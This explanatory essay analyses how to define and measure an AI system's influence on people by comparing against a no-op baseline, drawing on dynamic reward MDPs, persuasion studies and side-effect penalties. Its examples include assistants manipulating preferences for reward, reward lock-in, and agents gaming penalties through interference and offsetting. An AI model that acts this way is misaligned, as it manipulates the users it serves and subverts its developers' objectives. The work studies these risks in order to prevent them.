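# Defining undesirable AI influence on people by comparison with a no-op baseline

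## What it means to say that an AI system influenced someone

AI systems can change the people who use them. A recommender system, the software that picks the next post or video on a platform, can shift what a viewer enjoys. A chatbot can change what its user believes or how they feel about a decision. This matters especially for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act according to people's preferences, because the usual methods assume those preferences are fixed and have the system learn and then satisfy them. A system that can also alter preferences can do well either by giving people what they want or by changing what they want into something easier to provide.

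Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily. Training rewarded the assistant for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health produced more satisfaction than continually encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and quite content, an outcome her earlier self might have found horrifying. Any argument about which Alice's view should count first requires settling what it means for the assistant to have influenced her at all.

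### Relative to what?

Saying that an AI system influenced someone means comparing that person with a baseline. The obvious baseline is the same person at an earlier time. For example, a researcher could record what she wants in January, before she starts using the system, record it again in December, and attribute any difference to the system.

Comparing a person before and after they use an AI system can suggest influence that didn't occur and miss influence that did. For example, two imaginary users of a news app might be Ana and Tom. Ana had no interest in gardening in January but reads about little else by December. In between she moved to a house with a garden, and she would have taken up gardening even without the app, so the app didn't cause the change. Tom believed in January that a certain diet cures migraines, and he still believes it in December. But the app sent him a steady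 supply of testimonials, and without them he would have lost faith in the diet by the summer, so the app influenced him even though his belief stayed the same.

A before-and-after comparison can get even the direction of an effect wrong. Suppose a reader's hostility to some group rises from 2 to 4 on a ten-point scale while she uses the app, but would have risen to 7 without it. Her hostility rose by 2 points, but the app kept it 3 points lower than it would otherwise have been.

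Cases like Tom's are easy to overlook because nothing seems to happen. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, at first endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained to satisfy Charlie's initial preferences would probably encourage those patterns, even if Charlie would eventually have questioned them. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, meaning that the system keeps someone "unnaturally" in one frame of mind. Applying this definition requires an account of what would have happened naturally.

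So the comparison has to be between the person with the system and the same person without it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) had already proposed judging recommenders this way, by comparison with how users' preferences would have changed without them. The 2024 paper turns this idea into a general definition. The drawback is that nobody can observe what Tom would have been like if he had not used the app.

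### A model in which the person can change

The definition uses five terms. A *policy* is the rule by which an AI system chooses its action in each situation. The *state* is the situation outside the person, such as what is on the screen or in the fridge. The *cognitive state* is everything inside the person that affects how they evaluate what the AI does, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, though where to draw that boundary is a separate question. A *reward function* records numerically how a person in a given cognitive state evaluates each action and outcome. The *horizon*, written H, is the number of future steps over which the system's objective adds up reward.

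Researchers usually model an AI's decisions as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and one reward function. The AI's task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over the horizon. Because the same reward function evaluates every step, an MDP used in the ordinary way cannot represent a person changing their mind about what they want.

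Carroll and colleagues therefore extend it to a *dynamic reward MDP*, or DR-MDP, which they write as a tuple ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

- S is the set of states.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person could come to be in. A single one is θ.
- A is the set of actions open to the AI.
- T is the transition function, T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t). Given the current state, the current cognitive state and the AI's action, it gives the probability of each combination of next state and next cognitive state.
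- R_θ is a family of reward functions, one for each θ. The number R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) is the value that a person in cognitive state θ places on the AI's taking action a_t in state s_t and ending up in s_{t+1}.

The transition function now describes how the person changes as well as how the world changes, and the AI's action is one cause of those changes. With a family of reward functions, the same event can have several values, depending on which version of the person evaluates it.

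According to the paper, the extension is needed because adding the person's cognitive state to an ordinary MDP's state, with a single reward function that depends on it, either assumes an answer to the question of which self should judge or leaves it open. If the reward at each step is whatever the person feels at that step, the modeller has already decided that the current self is always the right judge. If the reward is something else, the modeller still has to choose which self judges, and ordinary notation makes it hard to express how a person in one cognitive state evaluates what happens to them in another. People do make such evaluations. For example, someone free of manipulation can think very badly of a future in which she is happily manipulated.

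The model also assumes that the reward functions and the way people move between cognitive states are known. In practice, someone would have to learn them from data, which is hard, but the assumption is harmless for defining influence.

### The definition

Suppose that one of the AI's actions is to do nothing. The *no-op policy*, π_noop, always takes that action, and it stands in for the system's absence. (How good a stand-in it is depends heavily on the system, since it is far from obvious what "nothing" would be for a recommender that has to show the user something.)

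Under any policy the person passes through a series of cognitive states, a path (θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1}). Chance plays a part in how people change, so what the model yields is a probability for every possible path. In Definition 5, Carroll and colleagues call the distribution of paths under the no-op policy, P(path | π_noop), the *natural evolution*. Definition 6 then reads: a policy π influences the person if

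P(path | π) ≠ P(path | π_noop).

The paper speaks of influencing "the reward", because each cognitive state comes with its own reward function, but the comparison is the same.

Because the definition compares whole paths, a system can influence someone without changing where she ends up. If it makes her miserable for a month and she then recovers completely, it has still influenced her. Paths can also differ when surveys show no difference. Suppose that without the system, a person becomes an optimist or a pessimist with equal chances and stays that way, while with the system, she becomes one or the other with equal chances and then switches. A survey of many such people at any single moment would find half optimists and half pessimists in both conditions, but the system has influence because people switch only when it is present.

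Comparing distributions also means that influence, in this sense, is a property of a policy rather than of a single episode. Suppose 10 in 100 people of a certain kind would adopt a belief without the system, and 30 in 100 would adopt it with the system. The policy influences people of this kind, but we can't tell from the two distributions which of the 30 would have adopted the belief anyway. The formal definition therefore differs from the ordinary claim "the chatbot changed his mind", which is about one man and one event.

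In the limiting case, defined in an appendix to the paper (Definition 12), a person is *uninfluenceable* in a given DR-MDP if every available policy produces the natural evolution, that is, if P(path | π) = P(path | π_noop) for all π. Such a person may still change a great deal, but nothing the AI can do affects how. Uninfluenceability depends on the AI as much as on the person. Someone whom a chess program cannot influence may be open to influence from a chatbot with a wider range of actions. Carroll and colleagues introduce the term for settings where a system cannot exert "any significant influence", but the formula is stricter, since a single policy with a minute effect breaks the equality. Outside of toy models, probably nobody who uses an AI system is uninfluenceable in this strict sense.

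### Bob and the conspiracy content

The paper's simplest example has a single external state, which can be ignored, and a man called Bob with two possible cognitive states. *Natural* Bob dismisses conspiracy theories, while *influenced* Bob is a conspiracy theorist. At each step, the AI can either show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Whatever his current cognitive state, showing him the content makes him influenced at the next step, and doing nothing makes him natural. Bob starts out natural.

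Each version of Bob has a reward function that puts a value on each action:

| Who evaluates | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

The values for showing the content come from the paper's discussion of Bob, and the do-nothing values come from another example, about a woman called Diana. Carroll and colleagues describe her states, actions, transitions and rewards as mathematically identical to Bob's.

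The numbers in each row apply at every step, whatever cognitive state Bob is in. Natural Bob does not want to see conspiracy content, even in a future where he has become a conspiracy theorist. Influenced Bob always wants to see it, even when he might have returned to his natural state. So the two Bobs disagree about the same events, and neither defers to the other's preferences.

With a horizon of four steps, Bob's path looks like this under some of the policies the AI might follow:

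| The AI's policy | Bob's path | Influence? |
|---|---|---|
| Always do nothing | natural, natural, natural, natural | no: this is the natural evolution |
| Always show the content | natural, influenced, influenced, influenced | yes |
| Show it at the first step, then do nothing | natural, influenced, natural, natural | yes |
| Show it only when Bob is already influenced | natural, natural, natural, natural | no |
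| Toss a fair coin at every step | any of eight paths, each with probability 1/8 | yes |

The fourth policy differs from the no-op policy but does not influence Bob. It would feed him conspiracy theories once he believed in them, but if he starts out natural, that situation never arises. Definition 6 considers only what actually happens to the person, so what a policy would do in other situations makes no difference.

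If Bob starts out influenced and the AI does nothing, his states are influenced, natural, natural, natural. If the AI instead shows him the content whenever he is influenced, he stays influenced at all four steps. A before-and-after comparison finds a change when the AI leaves Bob alone and no change when it keeps showing him conspiracy theories. This is the same problem as in the example of Tom's diet, but here the counterfactual is explicit. A judgment about a policy also applies only to a given starting state, since the same policy was harmless when Bob started out natural.

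Read literally, Definition 5 leaves out the effect of the AI's last action, because its path has H entries and begins with the starting state. If the AI shows Bob the content only at the fourth step, he becomes a conspiracy theorist in a fifth cognitive state that the path does not include, so the change does not count as influence. With a horizon of one, no policy could influence anybody under this definition. Adding one more entry to the path fixes the problem and matches the paper's notation for complete trajectories, which includes the cognitive state after the final action.

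### What the definition leaves open

The verdicts in the table of paths don't depend on the reward values. If all four numbers were different, Bob's paths under those policies would stay the same, and so would the answer to whether he was influenced. Whether Bob was influenced is therefore separate from how he feels about what happened to him. If both actions left Bob natural, he would be uninfluenceable, but he could still hate the content.

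How the change came about does not matter either. In discussing what a system can do with a longer horizon, Carroll and colleagues give both teaching a user a complex concept and manipulating a user's preferences as examples of influence. Both leave the person different from how they would otherwise have been. A tutoring program that left its pupils' cognitive states exactly as they would have been would be useless, and Carroll and colleagues note that beneficial influence may be the main purpose of educational assistants and therapy chatbots. The definition also does not require intent, so accidental side effects count as influence.

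This definition doesn't measure how much a system influenced someone. A system counts as having influence if the two distributions differ at all, whether it raises the chance of one odd belief by one in a million or convinces everyone it interacts with. Comparing amounts of influence requires a measure of distance between the distributions, and there is more than one reasonable choice.

Finally, saying that an AI system influenced someone does not imply that the influence was good or bad. The person's natural evolution is what happens when the AI does nothing, and it may include a slide into depression or into conspiracy theories they find without an AI's help. Carroll and colleagues say that this evolution is not guaranteed to be "perfect". A system that pulls someone out of such a slide also influences them.

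In one example, Diana is tired, lying on the couch and scrolling through bad news on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When she is tired, she does not want the nudges, but when she is energised, she always wants them, even for times when she will be tired and resent them. The model is the same as Bob's with different labels, so under Definition 6, always nudging influences Diana, just as always showing the content influences Bob. Yet few people would judge the two cases alike. In their table of results, the researchers mark always influencing Bob as undesirable and always nudging Diana as hard to assess. The mathematical model does not capture the difference between the two cases.

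It follows that three questions need to stay apart, because an answer to one of them does not settle the others.

*Was there influence?* This is a factual question about two distributions, and Definition 6 says what would answer it.

Whether training rewards influence depends on the objective that developers give the system. Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person. Suppose the objective adds up Bob's ratings over four steps, using the rating he gives each step at the time. Always showing the content then scores −100 + 100 + 100 + 100 = 200, and always doing nothing scores 40. If the objective instead rates every step by Bob's initial preferences, the same two policies score −400 and 40. Each policy affects Bob the same way in both calculations, but only the first objective rewards the AI for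 changing his preferences. Influence can also occur without an incentive. An app that lists articles strictly by date, with no training, may still change what its readers care about. An incentive may also have no effect if training fails to find the policies that exploit it.

Judging whether the influence is undesirable requires a standard from outside the definition. The person's own evaluations do not supply one without further argument, because natural Bob and influenced Bob reach opposite judgments. An incentive for influence does not show that anything is wrong either. For example, developers who reward a tutoring program for how well its pupils understand fractions create an incentive to influence those pupils, which most parents would welcome.

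## Deciding what to record about the person and how to compare it

Definition 6 compares two distributions of paths through a person's cognitive states. Nobody can record a whole cognitive state, so researchers applying the definition have to pick a part of it, such as a belief, a taste or a mood, and find something observable that tracks it. They also have to decide how to measure the difference between the two distributions. Either choice can determine whether they find any influence.

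### What a learned reward function contains

The obvious choice is to record the person's reward function. Carroll and colleagues define this as whatever function a developer would get by applying the best available *reward learning* technique to that person in a given cognitive state. Reward learning means observing someone's choices or ratings and fitting the reward function that best explains them.

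Most of these techniques assume *Boltzmann rationality*. On this assumption people usually choose the option they value more, and the larger the difference in value, the more reliably they choose it. For two options a and b,

P(choose a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(a) − R(b)))).

Suppose a reader clicks on a lurid headline rather than a sober one 73 percent of the time. The formula then assigns the lurid headline a reward 1 unit higher than the sober one. Only a difference in reward can explain her clicks in this formula, so even if she clicked because the headline misled her or because she was tired, that is counted as reward.

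Carroll and colleagues list several errors of this kind. A weak chess player seems to want to lose, someone who swore off donuts and then gave in seems to prefer donuts, and people who have just eaten breakfast seem to have stopped liking it. The techniques also usually assume that people have full information, so someone who chooses something because of a false belief seems to prefer it. For this reason, the paper uses the term "cognitive states" rather than "preferences".

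Carroll and colleagues don't consider this ideal, because they think a change in beliefs or in hunger should generally not count as a change in someone's reward function. But they doubt that anyone can cleanly separate such changes from changes in the reward function. One way would be to model people's biases and subtract them, but the same behaviour fits many combinations of bias and preference. The chess player may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well, and nobody can tell which from the moves alone. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) points out that Armstrong and Mindermann had proved more generally that, without normative assumptions, nobody can learn both how rational a person is and what they prefer by observing them. The other way would be to question people only when they are calm, impartial and fully informed,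 but nobody is ever in that state.

### Separating beliefs from preferences

Treating everything about a person as one reward function hides whether an AI informed or deceived them, which matters for judging its influence. Suppose Omar and Lena both plan to buy a herbal sleeping aid. Omar takes a blood thinner that reacts dangerously with the herb, and a chatbot tells him so. Lena takes no medication, but the chatbot warns her of a danger it made up. Both now refuse to buy the herb. A reward function learned from their choices would show the same drop in the reward for buying it.

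Asking about their beliefs helps only if the researcher also knows the facts. Suppose Omar and Lena each first thought there was a 10 percent chance that the herb would harm them and now think there is a 90 percent chance. Their changes in belief are identical too. The researcher can distinguish the two cases only by scoring each belief against the facts, for example with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the herb would harm them, 0 if not). The herb would harm Omar but not Lena, so his error falls from 0.81 to 0.01 and hers rises from 0.01 to 0.81.

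The same problem occurs in real conversations. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers had chatbots argue for or against conspiracy theories and found that debunking had no inherent advantage in changing average beliefs. The size of a change in belief is therefore weak evidence of whether the chatbot was telling the truth.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a model that keeps these things apart. It has a world state x, a preference state θ, a belief state b, the AI's action a, and an *interaction structure* m, which covers how the AI presents information, frames options and asks for input. These evolve together:

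(x_{t+1}, θ_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) ~ P(· | x_t, θ_t, b_t, a_t, m_t).

In this notation, θ covers only preferences, whereas in a DR-MDP it stands for the whole cognitive state. The model includes both the person's beliefs and the world they are about, so it can represent the difference between Omar and Lena. A change could come from the actions, which a learned policy chooses, or from the interface, which designers choose, so separating a from m helps locate the cause. The model has no variable for mood, so a researcher who cares about moods would have to add one or include them in the preference state.

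Kanwal and Tran also divide preferences into four layers:

- *Short-term wants* are urges for comfort, pleasure or relief.
- *Instrumental goals* are preferences for actions as means to an outcome. People often keep the goal and change the means.
- *Identity* covers longer commitments and standards, including who someone takes themselves to be.
- *Values* are abstract and fairly persistent, such as security, achievement or benevolence.

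The layers can conflict. In one of Kanwal and Tran's examples, someone works more to earn money for their family, and the extra work undermines their commitment to the family. An AI system can also change one layer without changing the others. For example, a video app might make a man crave short clips while he still thinks of himself as a reader and values learning. A record of his viewing would show only a new preference, while a layered record would show a new craving that conflicts with things he still cares about. Kanwal and Tran suggest measuring such conflict by comparing the actions that would be best according to each layer.

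This much detail is hard to record. Researchers can't observe θ or b directly and must infer them from behaviour, feedback and language, which brings back the difficulty of telling preferences from mistakes. Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave open how to divide θ into layers. Each extra variable also needs its own questions and more participants, and a researcher who tests twenty variables will probably find a difference in at least one of them by chance. For most studies, it seems more realistic to record a few factual beliefs alongside the choice of interest, and to add layers where there is a specific reason to expect conflict between them.

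### Choices, ratings and survey answers

Whatever part of the cognitive state a researcher picks, the data will be proxies. Economists often use *revealed preferences*, which they infer from what people choose, while *stated preferences* come from asking people. Franklin and colleagues point out that choices reflect limited time and knowledge, and that answers may be dishonest or depend on the wording of the question. People also judge an item differently on its own than beside an alternative, so a star rating and a choice between two films can disagree even when nothing has gone wrong. According to Franklin and colleagues, recommender companies have largely given up on ratings because past behaviour predicts future behaviour better. That is a good reason if the aim is to predict clicks, but clicks may still be a poor record of what someone values.

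Approval ratings are also a risky proxy because a company that used them to check for harmful influence could mistake more harmful conversations for better ones. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for cases where it might distort a user's beliefs about reality, make the user's value judgements for them, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations on which users had given feedback, those the researchers flagged as moderate or severe got more thumbs-up ratings than the baseline.

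In the same study, Sharma and colleagues illustrate their categories with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. The person might come to believe that the forest is mere scrubland, might give in to pressure to rank economic needs above it, or might submit an AI-written comment that misstates their position. A record of the comment alone would not show which of these had happened. Chat logs often don't show a person's values or what they did after the chat, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for distortion rather than distortion itself.

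Measuring survey answers instead of behaviour can also change which version of a system appears to have the most influence. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to persuade UK adults to sign real petitions, while a control group talked with an AI about something neutral. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also raised support for the petitions on a survey scale. But the effects on support and signing were almost uncorrelated across the 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment (r = 0.05), and similarly across the eight persuasion strategies in the second (r = 0.18).

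These correlations are very imprecise because they rest on 15 and 8 data points. The 95 percent intervals, by the usual approximation, are about −0.5 to 0.5 and −0.6 to 0.8, so a moderate correlation is still possible. I find two other results from the experiments more informative.

 

Telling the AI to supply facts about the issue was one of the best ways to change attitudes. It was the least effective of the eight strategies for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The AI changed attitudes mainly among people who had not supported the cause, and behaviour mainly among people who already had. A survey of opinions would miss most of the effect on existing supporters, who had little reason to change their minds.

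The two kinds of proxy can still agree on broader comparisons. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI beat human persuaders at changing attitudes and professional canvassers at getting people to give to charity. However, the researchers had chosen the AI's strategy for raising donations, so this result doesn't show that a survey could have identified the best strategy. In the conspiracy experiments, the effects on private belief and public behaviour also differed. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* reports that when the chatbots followed their instructions, debunking moved people's willingness to post on social media away from conspiracies about three times as far as promotion moved it towards them.

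### When asking changes the answer

Asking people about their preferences can change those preferences. Kanwal and Tran review decades of research in which people seem to assemble an answer on the spot. For example, people look more favourably on a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the numbers are equivalent. Their preferences also vary with the order of the questions and with whether they are asked to choose between options, rate them or price them. Kanwal and Tran conclude that elicitation "is itself an intervention in preference formation", so their model includes the way the AI asks for input in m, one of the causes of the next preference state.

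This doesn't always spoil a comparison. Suppose a researcher studies a news app's effect on trust in vaccines by questioning users and non-users in January and again in June. If the January questions make everyone 5 points more trusting, that doesn't change the difference between the two groups.

A problem arises when the questions change how people respond to the system. For example, the January survey might make app users read posts about vaccines more critically, so that the app lowers their trust by 4 points instead of 10. The researcher would then find an effect of 4 points, which is correct only for people who have taken the survey. One solution is to survey only half of each group in January and everyone in June. The June gap between users and non-users would then be 4 points among people surveyed twice and 10 points among people surveyed once.

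Asking people questions can change their preferences, and recording their ordinary clicks avoids this problem. Choosing what to click can also change preferences, especially weak or uncertain ones, but people would have made those choices anyway, so recording them has no additional effect.

### Three ways to measure the difference

Once researchers have a proxy, they need to compare its distribution under the AI's policy with its distribution under the no-op policy. Suppose they ask people whether they are against a proposal, neutral or for it, and score the answers −1, 0 and +1. Under the no-op policy, 30 percent are against, 40 percent are neutral and 30 percent are for. Three AI policies might give these results:

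| Policy | Against | Neutral | For | Mean shift | Total variation | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 30% | 40% | 30% | – | – | – |
| A | 45% | 10% | 45% | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 15% | 40% | 45% | +0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| C | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The *mean shift* is the average score under the AI's policy minus the average under the no-op policy. The no-op average is 0. Policy B gives −0.15 + 0.45 = +0.30. Policy A gives −0.45 + 0.45 = 0, even though it has polarised the population and left only a quarter of the neutral group in place. The mean shift cannot detect a change in which movements in opposite directions cancel.

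*Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. For A this is (0.15 + 0.30 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.30, and for B it is (0.15 + 0 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.15. This is the smallest share of the population that would have to change their answer to turn one distribution into the other. Total variation detects polarisation but does not measure how far people move. A policy that turned 15 percent of people from opponents into neutrals would score the same as B, which in effect turns 15 percent from opponents into supporters.

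The *Wasserstein distance* takes this into account. If each distribution is a pile of earth, the distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves. Producing A requires moving 15 percent from neutral to against and 15 percent from neutral to for, each by one unit, which gives 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30. Producing B requires moving 15 percent by two units, from against to for, which also gives 0.30. The policy that only turned opponents into neutrals would give 0.15.

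So B has more influence than A by the first measure, half as much by the second and the same amount by the third. None of these measures is correct in general. The mean shift is useful if the worry is that a chatbot pushes everyone towards one party, but it is nearly useless for polarisation. Wasserstein distance suits cases where a big change of mind matters more than a small one, but it requires believable distances between answers, which surveys rarely provide. If the step from "neutral" to "for" were twice as large as the step from "against" to "neutral", the Wasserstein distances for A and B would both rise to 0.45, and the mean shift for A would rise from zero to +0.15.

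To limit how much a system may influence someone, Kanwal and Tran propose measuring the distance between the average preference states expected under two policies. With preferences scored from −1 to +1, policy A would count as no influence because its average matches the no-op policy's. Encoding the answers differently can fix this. If each person's answer is a list of three numbers, with a 1 for the position they hold and 0 for the others, the expected state is the share of people holding each position, and A differs from the no-op policy. Kanwal and Tran also mention Jensen–Shannon divergence for preferences that take the form of probability distributions. It measures how much one person's answer reveals, on average, about which of two equally likely policies that person was under. It is about 0.09 bits for A and 0.03 for B, so it ranks them in the same order as total variation. Carroll,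 Dragan and colleagues' 2022 paper on recommenders instead uses a distance based on engagement.

### The same percentages, different people

Policy C scores zero on every measure, but it may have changed most people's opinions. Suppose that everyone would have kept their original opinion under the no-op policy, but under C all the opponents become supporters and all the supporters become opponents. Sixty percent of people then hold the opposite view to the one they would have held under no-op. The percentage of people holding each opinion is still the same, so measures that use only those percentages cannot detect the change.

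Total variation gives the *minimum* share of people whose answer the system changed, so policy A must have changed at least 30 percent of people's answers and B at least 15 percent. In this example, the true share could be as high as 100 percent under any of the three policies. Equal population distributions are therefore not evidence that the system influenced no one, because everyone could still hold a different position from the one they would have held without it.

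Recording people's starting positions reveals the swap in this case. All the original opponents would have stayed opposed under the no-op policy, but all of them are in favour under C. Definition 6 detects the swap because the path from against to for never occurs under the no-op policy.

But a small change to the example defeats this as well. Suppose everyone starts out neutral and both policies lead to the same percentages, but the system reverses which side each person joins. The paths then have the same distribution too, so under Definition 6 the system had no influence, even though it caused 60 percent of people to end up on the other side.

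No experiment can directly show which individuals the system changed. Each person has two *potential outcomes*, as statisticians call them: the answer they would give with the system and the answer they would give without it. As *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) explains, once a person has received one treatment, the outcome under the other is missing. Randomly assigning people to groups makes the groups comparable, so the researcher learns the distribution of answers with the system and the distribution without it, but not which answers in the two distributions belong to the same person.

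Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives an example from online testing in which half of the users shown the old version of a page click, as do half of those shown the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have made every non-clicker click and every clicker stop. Kallus shows that data can usually only put bounds on the share of people affected in a given direction. In this example, the share who would have clicked on the old version but not on the new one could be anywhere from 0 to 50 percent.

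The same reasoning applies to the earlier example of a policy that raises the share of people who adopt a belief from 10 in 100 to 30 in 100. The policy must have led between 20 and 30 of every 100 people to adopt the belief, and it may also have kept up to 10 others from adopting it.

### What researchers can still learn about individuals

Dividing people into subgroups can narrow these ranges. Suppose half the users in Kallus's example are newcomers and half are regulars. If 90 percent of newcomers click on the old page and 10 percent on the new one, and regulars do the reverse, the overall click rate is still 50 percent for both pages. But at least 80 percent of newcomers must have stopped clicking because of the change. Applying the bounds to each group and averaging shows that between 40 and 50 percent of all users stopped.

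Subgroups can also rule out large hidden effects. If the click rate on both pages is 90 percent for newcomers and 10 percent for regulars, the range shrinks to between 0 and 10 percent. A characteristic that doesn't predict clicking, such as the last digit of someone's phone number, would leave it at 0 to 50. Kallus proves that some range remains except in special cases. The people who used the system must also be comparable to those who didn't. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* points out that if people chose whether to use the system and the researcher assumes nothing about why, the possible range for even the *average* effect always includes zero.

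Researchers can also measure the same person several times. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), each participant completed ten tasks in random order: three without AI, three after talking to an ordinary chatbot, three after talking to a more sycophantic one, and one under a randomly chosen condition. The sycophantic chatbot had the same instructions as the ordinary one, plus one to help participants feel confident in the way they were leaning. This design lets researchers compare a person's decisions with and without AI, and estimate whether some people are consistently easier to sway than others.

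The design still doesn't show what the same person would have decided on the same task without the chatbot. It compares different tasks, and three per condition is a small sample of anyone's behaviour. It also works best for effects that wear off. If the first conversation makes someone more trusting of chatbots in general, the later tasks without AI no longer show what that person was like before. Random order spreads this problem evenly across the conditions but doesn't remove it, so the method is a poor fit for studying slow changes in identity or values.

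Following people over time raises another difficulty because random assignment guarantees comparable groups only at the moment of assignment, as Vikström, Ridder and Weidner (2017) show in *Bounds On Treatment Effects On Transitions*. Suppose there are two groups, each with 100 people who doubt some claim. In both, 50 are open-minded and 50 will never change their minds. In the group without an app, 40 percent of the remaining open-minded doubters come to accept the claim each month, while in the group with the app, all 50 accept it in the first month.

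In the second month, the group without the app has 80 doubters left, of whom 12, or 15 percent, change their minds. The group with the app has 50 doubters left, and none of them change their minds. Only the stubborn doubters remain in the app group, which makes it look as though the app has made doubters more stubborn. This mistake comes from comparing only the people who are still doubters in the second month, and comparing the full paths of everyone originally assigned to each group avoids it. Vikström and colleagues show that the effect on such later transitions can in general only be bounded.

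## Choosing what "without the AI" means

After deciding what to record about people and how to measure a difference, a researcher still needs a second distribution to compare with the first. This was easy in Bob's case because doing nothing was one of the AI's two actions. For a real product, someone has to decide what "doing nothing" would be, and that decision can change both the size and direction of the measured influence.

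### One app, four measurements

Imagine a news app in a city that is considering closing its centre to cars. After a year, 50 percent of the app's users support the closure. A researcher could compare this with any of four figures:

| Baseline | Share who support the closure | Measured influence of the app |
|---|---|---|
| The same users at the start of the year | 40% | +10 points |
| The same users without the app | 48% | +2 points |
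| The app showing random articles | 35% | +15 points |
| The previous version of the app | 55% | −5 points |

Each of these results is calculated correctly. Support in the city would have grown from 40 to 48 percent without the app, so the comparison with the start of the year includes 8 points that the app didn't cause. Showing random articles would have left support 13 points lower than having no app, perhaps because readers would have seen less about local plans. The previous version raised support by 7 points compared with no app and the current one raises it by 2, so the update made the app less influential.

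If p is the share with the app and b is the share under the baseline, the measured influence is p − b. Changing the baseline changes the result by the difference between the two baselines, whatever the app does. Better data about the app's users can't settle a disagreement between someone who reports +15 and someone who reports −5, because they are answering different questions. An editor who wants to know what the update did needs the −5, while a city councillor who wants to know whether the app has shifted local opinion needs the +2.

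### The starting state and the missing app

The starting state is the easiest baseline to measure, since it only requires asking people once before they use the system. In a short study it may be nearly right. If people talk to a chatbot for ten minutes about an obscure by-law, few would have changed their minds in that time without it. Over a year it fails for the reasons that Ana's gardening and Tom's diet illustrated. In their 2022 paper on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues use initial preferences as one of their baselines but call this a very crude proposal, because people routinely change without a recommender.

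When most people say "without the AI", they mean something closer to the system never having existed than to it doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe the aim of doing better than "the status quo of the system not existing". But their formal baseline is a policy of always taking the no-op action, and a system that does nothing can still affect people. For example, a father who has installed an app to monitor his son's messages may stop asking about them, even if the app never sends an alert. If the app had never existed, he would have kept asking.

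"Never existed" also doesn't specify who is without the app. If one reader deletes the news app but her neighbours keep it, she will still hear about its articles from them. The share of supporters among people like her may be 48 percent in a city full of app users and different in a city where nobody has the app. The first figure is relevant to her decision to delete the app, and the second to the city's decision to allow it.

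### Three baselines from work on side effects

AI researchers had already faced this choice with agents that act on objects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, looked for a way to make an agent complete its task without needless disruption, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. At each step, they subtract a penalty from the agent's reward:

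r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

Here r is the reward for the task, s_{t+1} is the state that the agent's action leads to, s′_{t+1} is the baseline state, d measures how far the first is from the second, and β sets how much this matters. They compare three baselines:

- The *starting state* is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the beginning.
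- The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had behaved exactly as it did until its last action, and had then done nothing.

The no-op policy in Definition 6 is an inaction baseline, since it starts at the first step and continues to the end.

When the baseline is the starting state, an agent has a reason to prevent changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference* and test for it in a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, the world can never return to its starting state. The agent can reach its goal just as quickly without touching the dish, but with two of the three distance measures they tried, it learned to take the dish off the belt. The third measure gave the maximum penalty whatever the agent did, so it had no effect on behaviour.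 With either of the other two baselines, the agent mostly left the sushi alone.

The equivalent for people is a system that blocks natural change. Suppose a widower starts talking to an AI companion a month after his wife's death, and the developers penalise the companion for any change in his state of mind since their first conversation. He would slowly recover without the companion, but the penalty would count his recovery as a side effect, so the companion would have an incentive to keep him grieving.

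The inaction baseline removes this problem, because the widower would also recover if the companion did nothing. But it creates another, which Krakovna and colleagues call *offsetting*. In a second simulation, the conveyor belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase departs from the baseline and incurs a penalty at every later step. Five of the eight penalties combined with this baseline led the agent to rescue the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt. A sixth penalty sometimes did. The other two applied only to irreversible losses. Since the agent could always put the vase back, taking it off incurred no penalty, and the agent had no reason to return it to the belt.

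When an AI influences people, offsetting would mean undoing a benefit. Suppose a chatbot receives a reward of 10 when a smoker completes his first month without cigarettes, and a penalty of 0.5 for every month in which he differs from how he would have been without the chatbot. Without it, he would have kept smoking. If he stays off cigarettes for a year, the chatbot scores 10 − 12 × 0.5 = 4. If it talks him back into smoking after the first month, it scores 10 − 0.5 = 9.5.

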